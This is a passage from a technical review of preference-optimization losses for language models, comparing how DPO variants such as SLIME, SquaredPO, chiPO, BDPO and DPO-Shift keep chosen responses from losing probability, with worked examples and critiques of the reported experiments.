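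Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine several measures and drop the reference policy altogether. Their loss has three terms. An SFT term raises the chosen response. A second term penalises the model for giving very low probability to any token in the rejected response:

$$\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big], \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u).$$

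The third term enlarges the gap between the two log-probabilities and switches off completely once the gap reaches 1.5.

SLIME protects the rejected response because, as Afanasyev and Iov point out, rejected answers are often fluent and partly right, so suppressing every token in them can damage the model's grammar and reasoning. The protection also helps the chosen response: if the rejected response cannot fall far, the model has to widen the gap by raising the chosen one. In the medicine example, if each answer is treated as a single token, the total SLIME loss at the published settings is 0.20 under Policy A and 2.47 under Policy B. The SFT term accounts for only 0.27 of that difference, because its coefficient is 0.1, and the protection of the rejected answer accounts for the other 2.00.

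Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a third of UltraFeedback for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the rest for preference training, and they report better results than DPO and SimPO on two benchmarks of conversational quality. They used one random seed, and their main comparison does not include DPO with a plain SFT term, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain requires the more elaborate design.

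### What a constraint costs

Each remedy adds hyperparameters to set. The SFT term has one, PRO adds $\alpha$, and SLIME has eight. A coefficient that is too small still lets chosen responses lose probability, and one that is too large changes what the model learns. Afanasyev and Iov kept all eight of SLIME's hyperparameters fixed across their three models, which is reassuring, but the models were similar in size and trained on the same data.

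This second danger is greatest for the SFT term. Picking one answer over another doesn't mean the rater thinks it is a good answer, but the SFT term treats the chosen text as a target. Someone who prefers "No, do not combine them" to "No, never" might have liked "Ask a pharmacist, because it depends on the dose" better still. Once the margin reaches $\log 4$, the DPO gradient has a weight of 0.2 on the chosen log-probability, while an SFT term with coefficient 1 still has a weight of 1. Minimizing the combined loss on this pair alone leads to another extreme solution, in which the chosen answer has probability 1 and the pharmacist answer has probability 0.

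Guo and colleagues similarly object that adding supervised or regression signals to DPO may compromise the original purpose of alignment. This objection is stronger for chat data, where the chosen answer may simply be the less bad of two, than for data whose chosen responses are known to be right, such as the mathematics solutions that Pang and colleagues used.

DPOP and C2-DPO avoid this pull toward a probability of 1 because they refer back to the reference policy, but they also inherit its flaws. If the reference gives a mediocre chosen answer a high probability, DPOP penalizes lowering that probability even when the freed probability would go to something better. A KL penalty on the full distribution covers all responses rather than only the chosen ones, but it has to be estimated from sampled responses, and it discourages good changes along with bad ones.

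### Losses that depend on more than the margin

The argument so far defeats only losses that depend on the margin alone. Suppose we halve the weight on the rejected log-ratio and change nothing else:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This loss is 0.34 under Policy A and 0.95 under Policy B, compared with 0.69 at the reference. It distinguishes the two policies and treats Policy B as worse than the reference, without using a separate term, other responses or a likelihood target. The f-divergence losses of Pipano and colleagues also depend on more than the margin.

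The half-weighted loss still does not fix the level. If the rejected answer falls to about 0.0007, the chosen answer can stay at 0.04 and the loss again matches Policy A's. Supporters of constraints can raise this as an objection, but DPOP has the same gap. When the level is negative, the expression inside DPOP's sigmoid is twice the expression above, so its penalty is equivalent to halving the weight on the rejected response and doubling $\beta$. If DPOP counts as a repair, it is hard to argue that reweighting cannot.

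A method from March 2026 makes the same point in practice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, describe their approach as an asymmetric constraint, although it adds no separate term and so counts as loss reshaping under the definitions used here. With $r$ for the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - \hat\alpha\, r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{r(y_w)-\tau}{r(y_l)},\,0,\,1\right).$$

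The target $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the two responses. The optimiser treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant. In the usual case, where the rejected response has lost probability, $\hat\alpha$ equals 1 until the margin reaches $\tau$, and training proceeds as in DPO. Once the margin exceeds $\tau$, $\hat\alpha$ drops below 1 and weakens the push on the rejected response, while the push on the chosen one keeps its full relative weight.

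This loss is 0.31 under both Policy A and Policy B when $\tau = 1$, because $\hat\alpha$ is defined so that the expression inside the sigmoid equals $\tau$. Any protection therefore has to come from the gradient, where the weight on the rejected response is 0.61 under Policy A and 0.90 under Policy B. The method reduces this weight least when both responses have already fallen furthest, so it would have to act before the decline has gone far.

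Huang and colleagues report that it works. They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which take both images and text, and found that the chosen reward did not decline as it had under DPO. They also outperformed models trained with DPO, IPO and SimPO on most tests of hallucination and general ability. Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the training set was a private collection of about 320,000 pairs. None of the listed baselines adds an SFT term. The result still directly challenges the claim that only a separate term can keep the chosen response from losing probability.

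## The case for changing the shape of the loss

Pipano and colleagues think that one reshaped term can resist displacement, with no coefficient beyond DPO's own $\beta$. They object that penalties such as DPOP's are ad hoc and add another number to tune. Instead, they derive a loss from the RLHF objective, replacing the KL penalty with a different f-divergence. All four of them also worked on the constrained alternative that Asadi et al. (2026) present in *C2-DPO*.

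### When the derivation works

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had already carried out this derivation for several divergences. The KL penalty in RLHF tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of response, and the paper aimed to make answers more varied rather than to address displacement.

The normalising constant cancels in DPO's derivation, but for most other divergences it ends up inside $f'$, where subtraction cannot remove it. Wang and colleagues avoid this with Lagrange multipliers. They maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the f-divergence, on condition that the probabilities sum to one and none is negative. Write $t(y)$ for $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the fraction of its reference probability that a response has kept. At the best policy, every response satisfies

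$$r(x,y) - \beta f'(t(y)) - \lambda + \alpha(y) = 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ comes from the sum condition and is the same for every response, so it cancels between two responses. The multiplier $\alpha(y)$ comes from the condition that $y$ cannot have negative probability, and it is zero whenever $y$ has some probability. So if the best policy gives every response at least a little, only $f'$ remains, and the Bradley–Terry model yields the f-DPO loss:

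$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues proved this for convex $f$, and Pipano and colleagues show that convexity is unnecessary. Provided that $f'$ has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The slope $f'$ is the rate at which the penalty changes as a response gains probability. If the slope goes to minus infinity at zero, removing a response's last bit of probability raises the penalty faster than any finite reward can offset, so the best policy never does it. The ordinary chi-squared divergence, with $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, fails because its slope at zero is only $-1$. Its best policy can give a response zero probability, and we can then no longer recover the difference in reward from the probabilities.

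### Where f is smallest

Many functions pass that test, so Pipano and colleagues need a way to choose among them. They start from the truncated problem that Asadi and colleagues studied for KL, in which the penalty covers only the labelled responses. They show that the truncated problem leads to the same f-DPO loss as the full problem for every function that passes the test.

Their next result concerns the point $c$ at which $f$ is smallest. Suppose that $c$ is at most 1, and that for each labelled response some unseen response has at least as high a reward. Then every solution of the truncated problem satisfies

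$$\pi(y\mid x) \le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for each labelled response. The proof takes a policy that breaks this limit and moves the excess probability to the best unseen response. Expected reward does not fall, the unseen response carries no penalty, and the penalty on the labelled response drops to its lowest possible value. The original policy therefore was not the best one.

DPO uses $f(t) = t\log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$ (about 0.368), so both labelled responses lose at least 63% of their probability in the truncated problem. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. They choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1 and gives the SquaredPO loss.

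*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which lies between the two. χPO adds the KL function to the chi-squared one, which corrects the slope at zero, and the sum is lowest at 0.567. The next table applies the three functions to the medicine example. As before, the chosen answer and "anything else" both have reward 1.39, the rejected answer has reward 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

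| Loss | $f(t)$ | Lowest point | Chosen | Rejected | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| DPO | $t\log t$ | 0.368 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| χPO | $(t-1)^2/2 + t\log t$ | 0.567 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| SquaredPO | $(\log t)^2/2$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best argument for SquaredPO is that, given the same preference and the same penalty on only two answers, the chosen answer loses nearly two thirds of its probability under DPO's function but none under SquaredPO's.

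### How much the theorem proves

The theorem gives an upper bound on the chosen response's probability, but preventing a decline requires a lower bound. For SquaredPO the upper bound is the reference probability, so the result removes one reason for a decline but does not prevent declines that have other causes. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved their condition necessary but not sufficient. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues also call it necessary in their conference slides, *SquaredPO*. They also acknowledge that the theorem describes optimal solutions and does not cover how an optimiser reaches them.

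The assumption about unseen responses is easier to accept. Even when the chosen response correctly solves a mathematics problem, the same solution worded differently should have the same reward.

A more serious difficulty is that many functions $f$ give the same divergence and the same loss but have different lowest points. For any constant $k$, replacing $f(t)$ with $f(t) + k(t-1)$ changes the divergence by $k$ times the difference between the total probabilities under the new policy and the reference, which is $k(1-1) = 0$. The slope becomes $f'(t)+k$, which moves the lowest point, but $k$ cancels in the loss because the loss subtracts one slope from another.

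For DPO, setting $k=-1$ gives $t\log t - t + 1$. This function passes the tractability test, defines the KL divergence and produces exactly the DPO loss. Its minimum is at $t=1$, so plain DPO counts as displacement-resistant by the criterion of Pipano and colleagues. Conversely, adding $t-1$ to SquaredPO's function moves its minimum down to $t=0.567$, the same as χPO's, without changing training.

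The truncated problem changes because the extra part no longer sums to zero when the sum covers only the labelled responses. With the shifted KL function, the solution for the medicine example gives probability 0.40 to the chosen answer, 0.10 to the rejected one and 0.50 to everything else. This policy has the same margin as the solution for the usual function, so both fit the DPO loss equally well. Many policies fit it, and the theorem describes the one that solves the truncated problem for a given $f$.

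Every strictly convex $f$ has a version with its minimum at 1, so we cannot use the condition to identify which losses are prone to displacement. If SquaredPO protects chosen responses in practice, the reason must be the shape of $f'$, because adding a constant to $f'$ does not change its shape.

### Scoring the two policies

Comparing Policies A and B from the previous section shows the effect of the bending. Policy A gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.60 and the rejected one 0.15, while under Policy B these have fallen to 0.04 and 0.01. The table gives each policy's loss at $\beta = 1$ for five members of the f-DPO family, including two from Wang and colleagues' list.

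| Divergence behind the loss | $f'(t)$, without constants | $t f''(t)$ | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | $\log t$ | $1$ | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | $t + \log t$ | $1+t$ | 0.693 | 0.078 | 0.209 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{t}{1+t}$ | $\frac{1}{1+t}$ | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.238 |
| Forward KL | $-1/t$ | $1/t$ | 0.693 | 0.127 | almost 0 |
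| SquaredPO | $(\log t)/t$ | $\frac{1-\log t}{t}$ | 0.693 | 0.054 | almost 0 |

DPO gives the two policies the same loss. Only χPO gives a lower loss to Policy A, the better policy. SquaredPO and the Jensen–Shannon and forward KL losses all give it a higher loss.

The column for $t f''(t)$ explains the pattern, because this quantity is the rate at which $f'$ changes with a response's log-ratio. Suppose both log-ratios fall by the same small amount and the chosen one stays higher. Under DPO, both falls change $f'$ equally, so the loss stays the same. If $t f''(t)$ grows with $t$, the chosen response's fall changes $f'$ more and the loss rises. If it shrinks as $t$ grows, the rejected response's fall changes $f'$ more and the loss decreases.

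SquaredPO gives each response an adaptive $\beta$ equal to $\beta/t$. Pipano and colleagues argue that this strengthens regularisation when the chosen response loses probability, because its adaptive $\beta$ grows. Under Policy B, the chosen answer's $\beta$ has grown tenfold, but the rejected answer's has grown fortyfold because its probability has fallen to a fortieth of what it was. The chosen answer subtracts 23 from the number inside the sigmoid, while the rejected answer adds 148.

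The forward KL row suggests that the benefits of a better divergence may not carry over into the loss. Forward KL favours Policy A when Fisch and colleagues add it to DPO as a separate penalty, but the order reverses when f-DPO builds it into the pair loss. A divergence restrains a policy by adding up what happens to every response, while the pair loss uses the divergence's slope at only two responses.

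χPO also does little to discourage Policy B, where its loss is 0.209, well below the 0.693 at the reference. As the pair collapses further at the same four-to-one ratio, the term $t$ approaches zero and the loss approaches DPO's 0.223. The same limitation applies to every f-DPO loss in which $f'$ rises with $t$. Whenever the chosen response has kept a larger fraction of its probability than the rejected one, $f'(t_w)$ exceeds $f'(t_l)$ and the loss is below its starting value. No convex $f$ can therefore give Policy B a higher loss than the reference. SquaredPO's function is not convex, but its slope starts to fall only when a response's probability has grown by more than a factor of $e$, so it does not help with responses that are losing probability.

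### What χPO was designed for

χPO was not designed to keep chosen responses probable. Huang and colleagues wanted to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's real quality falls as training moves it toward text where its estimates of reward are wrong. Up to constants, the chi-squared penalty is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the new policy's own responses. That average measures how well data from the reference policy cover the new one. It is 1.27 for Policy A and 4.52 for Policy B, whose favourite answers are rare in the reference.

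Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. They also show that adding an SFT term to DPO does not give the same guarantee unless the set of available policies is convex, which it isn't for language models. These results support reshaping the loss, but they concern the final model's reward and don't establish what happens to the probability of chosen responses.

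If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under χPO's objective has a ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of at most about $1+R/\beta$ for any response, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. With $R/\beta = 5$, those limits are roughly 6 and 148. The lower limit is about $e^{-R/\beta}$, or 0.007, in both cases. So the chi-squared term limits how much probability a response can gain but gives no extra protection against losing it. Limiting gains could help the labelled pair indirectly, since other responses could absorb less of its probability, but the χPO loss evaluates the ratio only for the two responses in the pair.

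### SquaredPO in training

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred summary. They made four passes through about 93,000 pairs of summaries using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the untrained model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

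| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

DPO made the model much worse after the first epoch and SquaredPO did not, which makes SquaredPO useful for anyone who trains for too long. But SquaredPO never beats the untrained model by more than one percentage point, and DPO's best result is slightly, though not significantly, higher than SquaredPO's. Preference training on this data improved the model little at best, so the trial mostly measures how well each loss avoids making the model worse.

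Pipano and colleagues call SquaredPO competitive with DPO, and results on the standard benchmarks support this. After one epoch, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answers to single instructions, were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, the scores for SquaredPO and DPO differed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

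The chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The gap widened with further training, as DPO's average kept dropping while SquaredPO's stayed fairly steady.

Pipano and colleagues also followed individual responses. Among chosen summaries that had lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. Each percentage covers only responses that had already started to fall, so it doesn't measure how many did. The results show that an early decline under DPO is much more likely to continue in some settings than in others, and that it was much less likely to continue under SquaredPO in both settings tested.

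### Does SquaredPO work by stopping early?

These results need an explanation, because the SquaredPO loss is lower for a collapsed pair. One possible explanation is that the gradient nearly vanishes before the probabilities of the two responses have changed much.

Pipano and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for every method. Suppose the chosen response stays at its reference probability while the rejected one falls by $s$ nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The input to the sigmoid is then $0.01\,s$ in DPO and $0.01\,s\,e^{s}$ in SquaredPO. The table shows the sigmoid's output, which is the loss's implied probability that the rater prefers the chosen response, and the push, which is the weight of the gradient on the rejected response's log-probability. The push is 0.005 for both losses when $s = 0$.

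| Fall in the rejected response | SquaredPO: output | SquaredPO: push | DPO: output | DPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.507 | 0.027 | 0.502 | 0.005 |
| 2 nats | 0.537 | 0.103 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 3 nats | 0.646 | 0.284 | 0.507 | 0.005 |
| 4 nats | 0.899 | 0.276 | 0.510 | 0.005 |
| 5 nats | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.512 | 0.005 |
| 6 nats | 1.000 | almost 0 | 0.515 | 0.005 |

SquaredPO pushes much harder on a pair for a short while, then stops. Its output reaches 0.95 after a fall of 4.2 nats, whereas DPO needs a margin of 294 nats to reach the same value. For a 40-token summary, that is more than 7 nats per token, so in practice DPO at this setting keeps pushing throughout training.

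SquaredPO does little to raise the chosen response's probability directly. The chosen response can contribute at most $\beta/e$ inside the sigmoid, which is 0.004 here, so making it more probable barely lowers the loss. When the rejected response has fallen by 3 nats, the push on it is 80 times the push on the chosen one. If the two are similar enough that lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, the chosen response is protected because this effect ends early.

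Flat win rates over four epochs fit this account well, since a model that has stopped learning from its pairs also stops deteriorating. The small gain over the untrained model fits too. But early stopping doesn't fully explain the second epoch, when only 10.91% of the Llama model's summaries that were already losing probability lost more. About nine in ten stopped falling or recovered. If the pairs had merely stopped affecting training, there would be no reason to expect such a widespread recovery.

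The adaptive $\beta$ may explain that part. Updates from other pairs can lower a chosen response's log-probability more than its rejected partner's. If the chosen response has fallen 5 nats and the rejected one 4.5, the sigmoid is far from saturated, and SquaredPO pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 8.6 and the rejected one down with a weight of 4.8. So for pairs in the wrong order, Pipano and colleagues are right that a fall strengthens the upward push on the chosen response. They also had to cap the exponent in $\beta/t$ at 50 nats to prevent overflow, which suggests that some responses fell a very long way, at least briefly.

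Pipano and colleagues didn't compare SquaredPO with DPO at a larger $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.7$, DPO would reach an output of 0.95 at the same margin of 4.2 nats, and a practitioner could make that change without a new loss. Even the common choice of $\beta = 0.1$ would lower the required margin to 29 nats. They tuned neither method, and they say the settings were standard for DPO. Until someone runs DPO at several values of $\beta$, their trial can't separate the effect of SquaredPO's shape from that of its much greater effective strength.

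### Limiting what the rejected response can contribute

Bounded DPO (BDPO), from *Rethinking DPO*, changes the loss only where the rejected response enters it. In place of the trained model's probability for that response, it uses a mixture with the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

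In terms of log-ratios, this is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\big(\lambda e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)} + 1-\lambda\big)\big]\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is DPO. With $\lambda = 0$, the rejected response has no effect, and the loss is MDPO's anchor with an offset of zero. For values in between, lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. At $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering it to zero reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen response's probability would.

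In the medicine example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the BDPO loss is 0.38 for Policy A and 1.81 for Policy B, against 0.69 at the reference. BDPO therefore gives the collapsed policy a higher loss than the starting point, which no convex f-DPO loss can do. Lowering the rejected response's probability cannot offset this increase, although it can under DPOP. If the chosen answer stays at 0.04 and the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, the BDPO loss is still 1.79.

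*Rethinking DPO* turns this into a guarantee for a single pair. If training starts at the reference policy and the loss falls at every step, then

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x).$$

If the loss is no higher than at the start, the expression in square brackets is at least zero. The chosen response's ratio is then at least $\lambda e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda$, which cannot be less than $1-\lambda$. The proof requires only that the final loss be no higher than the initial one, so the loss doesn't have to fall steadily during training.

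Real training averages the loss over many pairs, and some pairs can get worse while the average improves, but a weaker guarantee still holds. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, an average loss of at most $\log 2$ implies that the bracketed expression is at least zero on average, so the average level on the training data is at least $\log(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ that is $-0.69$, a typical drop in probability of at most half. An SFT term with coefficient 1 gives the same figure if it is not divided by length, so a reshaped loss can match the guarantee from a separate term. Neither guarantee rules out displacement in the strict sense, since the average can still be slightly negative.

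*Rethinking DPO* also justifies the bound by arguing that DPO's gradient grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, which contains $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. But training acts on the network through log-probabilities, and DPO's weight on those never exceeds $\beta$. The relative weight on the rejected and chosen responses matters more. DPO always weights them equally, while BDPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ starts by giving the rejected response half the chosen one's weight, and that ratio falls to 0.27 at Policy A and 0.02 at Policy B.

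BDPO and SquaredPO also differ most here. Both put little further pressure on a rejected response after its log-probability has fallen by a few nats, but SquaredPO then stops training on the pair, while BDPO keeps raising the chosen response. Like the SFT term, BDPO therefore pushes the chosen response's probability toward 1, although BDPO's push weakens as the loss shrinks.

To see how the probabilities move, *Rethinking DPO* trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme setting. Under DPO, both the chosen and the rejected responses lost probability, while under BDPO, DPOP and DPO+NLL the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. The KL divergence from the reference model was 177 for BDPO, 240 for DPOP, 347 for DPO+NLL and 372 for DPO. On this evidence, BDPO raised the probability of the chosen responses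 while staying closest to the reference, as one would hope from a loss whose pull weakens. Each figure comes from one run, with one coefficient per method, and a smaller coefficient on the likelihood term might have kept DPO+NLL closer to the reference.

BDPO does not meet the standard that Pipano and colleagues set, because it adds a hyperparameter, $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ is easier than choosing most penalty weights, since it lies between 0 and 1 and $1-\lambda$ is the fraction of probability that the single-pair guarantee protects. But a smaller $\lambda$, which gives more protection, also makes the loss depend less on the rejected response, so the model learns less from the comparison.

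## The case for reweighting the chosen and rejected updates

BDPO protects the chosen response by weakening the update that lowers the rejected response's probability. How much weakening is enough depends on the pair, because that update also changes the parameters that produce the chosen response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this coupling gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. If entanglement is what lowers the probability of chosen responses, a loss can prevent this by weighting the two updates correctly, without a likelihood target or a new divergence.

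### How one update moves both responses

A response's score is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. It points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest, and its length measures how strongly the log-probability reacts to a small step. Write $s_w$ for the chosen response's score and $s_l$ for the rejected one's. If a loss depends only on the two log-probabilities, the chain rule gives the direction of a gradient-descent step as

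$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = d_w\,s_w - d_l\,s_l.$$

Here $d_w$ is the weight that the loss puts on raising the chosen response, and $d_l$ is the weight on lowering the rejected one. The model and the text determine the scores, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the design of a loss affects the update only through these two weights. In DPO both weights equal $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin.

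To first order, a small step changes a log-probability by the inner product of the step and that response's score. The two log-probabilities therefore change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

In the first equation, $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ is how much the chosen response's update raises its own probability, and $d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is how much the rejected response's update lowers it. The rejected response's update has this effect only if the inner product is positive, meaning that the two scores point in broadly the same direction. *DPO-Shift* measured the inner product on the UltraFeedback test set with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B model and found that it was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, lowering the rejected response's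 probability raises the chosen one's.

With DPO's equal weights, the chosen response loses probability whenever $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|s_w\|^2$. The margin still grows, at a rate proportional to $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$.

A DPO step can lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response's score is longer than the chosen response's, because the inner product of the two scores cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is longer. One possible reason is that, at the softmax output layer, a token's score gets longer as its probability falls. Pushing the rejected response down therefore tends to lengthen its score, which may increase its downward pull on the chosen response relative to the chosen response's own upward push.

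If the chosen response has the longer score vector, a DPO step can instead raise the probability of both responses. Yuan and colleagues consider this dangerous in safety training, where the rejected response may be an answer the model should never give.

### The band of safe ratios

Let $\kappa$ be the cosine of the angle between the two scores, and suppose it is positive. Requiring that the chosen response not fall and that the rejected one not rise gives two conditions on $d_w/d_l$, the incentive ratio. Chen and colleagues combine them into what they call the disentanglement band:

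$$\kappa\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

Both responses lose probability below the band and gain it above. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive ratio raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

The table gives the rates of change for two pairs, with $d_l$ set to 1. Both pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and a chosen score of length 1. The rejected score has length 1 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second.

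| Length of rejected score | Band | Incentive ratio | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 1 (DPO) | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 1.5 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.875 | 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.875 | 1.5 | +0.30 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.875 | 2 | +0.80 | +0.15 | +0.65 |

DPO lowers the chosen response's probability on the pair with the longer rejected score, but not on the pair with equal scores. The margin still grows more than twice as fast on the pair with the longer rejected score. Weighting the chosen update 1.5 times as heavily as the rejected update prevents the drop, but it raises the rejected response's probability on the pair with equal scores.

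Only ratios from 1.2 to 1.25 work for both pairs. If another pair had a rejected score of length 2, its band would run from 1.6 to 2.5, and no single ratio would work for all three. This is the main argument for letting the ratio vary from pair to pair.

Weighting the chosen update too heavily can undo the preference training. With the rejected score of length 1.5, any ratio of chosen to rejected weight above 5.25 raises the rejected response's log-probability faster than the chosen one's, so the margin shrinks.

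The band also narrows as the scores become more alike. Its upper edge is $1/\kappa^2$ times its lower edge, a ratio of 1.56 when the cosine $\kappa$ is 0.8, 1.11 when it is 0.95 and 1.02 when it is 0.99. At a cosine of 1 the band is a single point, where the two updates cancel and neither response's probability changes.

Reweighting is limited when the chosen and rejected scores are parallel and the rejected score has the larger norm, because the margin can then grow only if both responses lose probability. In that case, a better ratio prevents displacement only by stopping the model from learning anything from the pair, at least to first order. Why some pairs have nearly parallel scores depends on the data and the model's internal geometry.

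### Ratios set by hand

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w) - f\beta\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Its incentive ratio is $1/f$, and the half-weighted loss in the discussion of constraints was the case $f = 0.5$. (The expression inside the sigmoid can also be split into a multiple of the margin and a multiple of the level, which bears on whether the loss hides a constraint.)

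The paper proves a trade-off by comparing one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same parameters. For a single pair, and up to a positive factor, the chosen log-probability ends higher than under DPO by

$$(1-f)\,\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,$$

while the margin changes, relative to DPO, by

$$(1-f)\big(\langle s_w,s_l\rangle - \|s_l\|^2\big).$$

The theorem uses a smoothed version of accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin), but the same bracket determines the sign. In measurements on UltraFeedback, the bracket was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so protecting the chosen response slows the growth of the margin for most pairs.

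With the rejected score of length 1.5 and $f = 2/3$, the chosen response's rate rises from −0.20 to +0.20, and the margin's rate drops from 0.85 to 0.50. With $f = 0.95$, the chosen response still falls, at a rate of −0.14, and it stops falling only when $f$ is 0.83 or less. The theorem therefore guarantees that the chosen response falls less than under DPO when the scores are aligned, but not that it stops falling. When the scores point in opposing directions, the chosen response does worse under DPO-Shift than under DPO.

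In training, small changes in $f$ had large effects. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about four times as high as after DPO. With $f = 1.05$, which lowers the ratio to 0.95, a Llama 3-8B model soon produced unreadable text.

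Keeping the chosen responses probable did not reliably improve the answers. The paper tested sixteen settings of $f$, some of which changed it gradually during training, and GPT-4o scored the models on MT-Bench. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama 3-8B, and three did with Qwen 2-7B. The best scores were 6.74 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 for Qwen, but picking the best of sixteen settings favours the new method. The setting $f = 0.95$ scored slightly below DPO with Llama and tied with it with Qwen. Both models did clearly worse than DPO at $f = 0.5$, so weakening the rejected update too much lowers answer quality.

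The paper also reports that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge in that test was given the dataset's reference answer and told to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a method that keeps the chosen text probable.

Because SimPO divides by length, it needs no new coefficient to set the ratio, which equals the rejected response's length divided by the chosen response's length. If scores grew in proportion to length, this ratio would be exactly in the middle of the band. Length is evidently an imperfect guide, because the average log-probability per token fell for both responses when Yuan and colleagues trained with SimPO on Reddit summaries.

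An SFT term changes the ratio too. If its coefficient is $\lambda$ and the preference part is DPO, the ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}.$$

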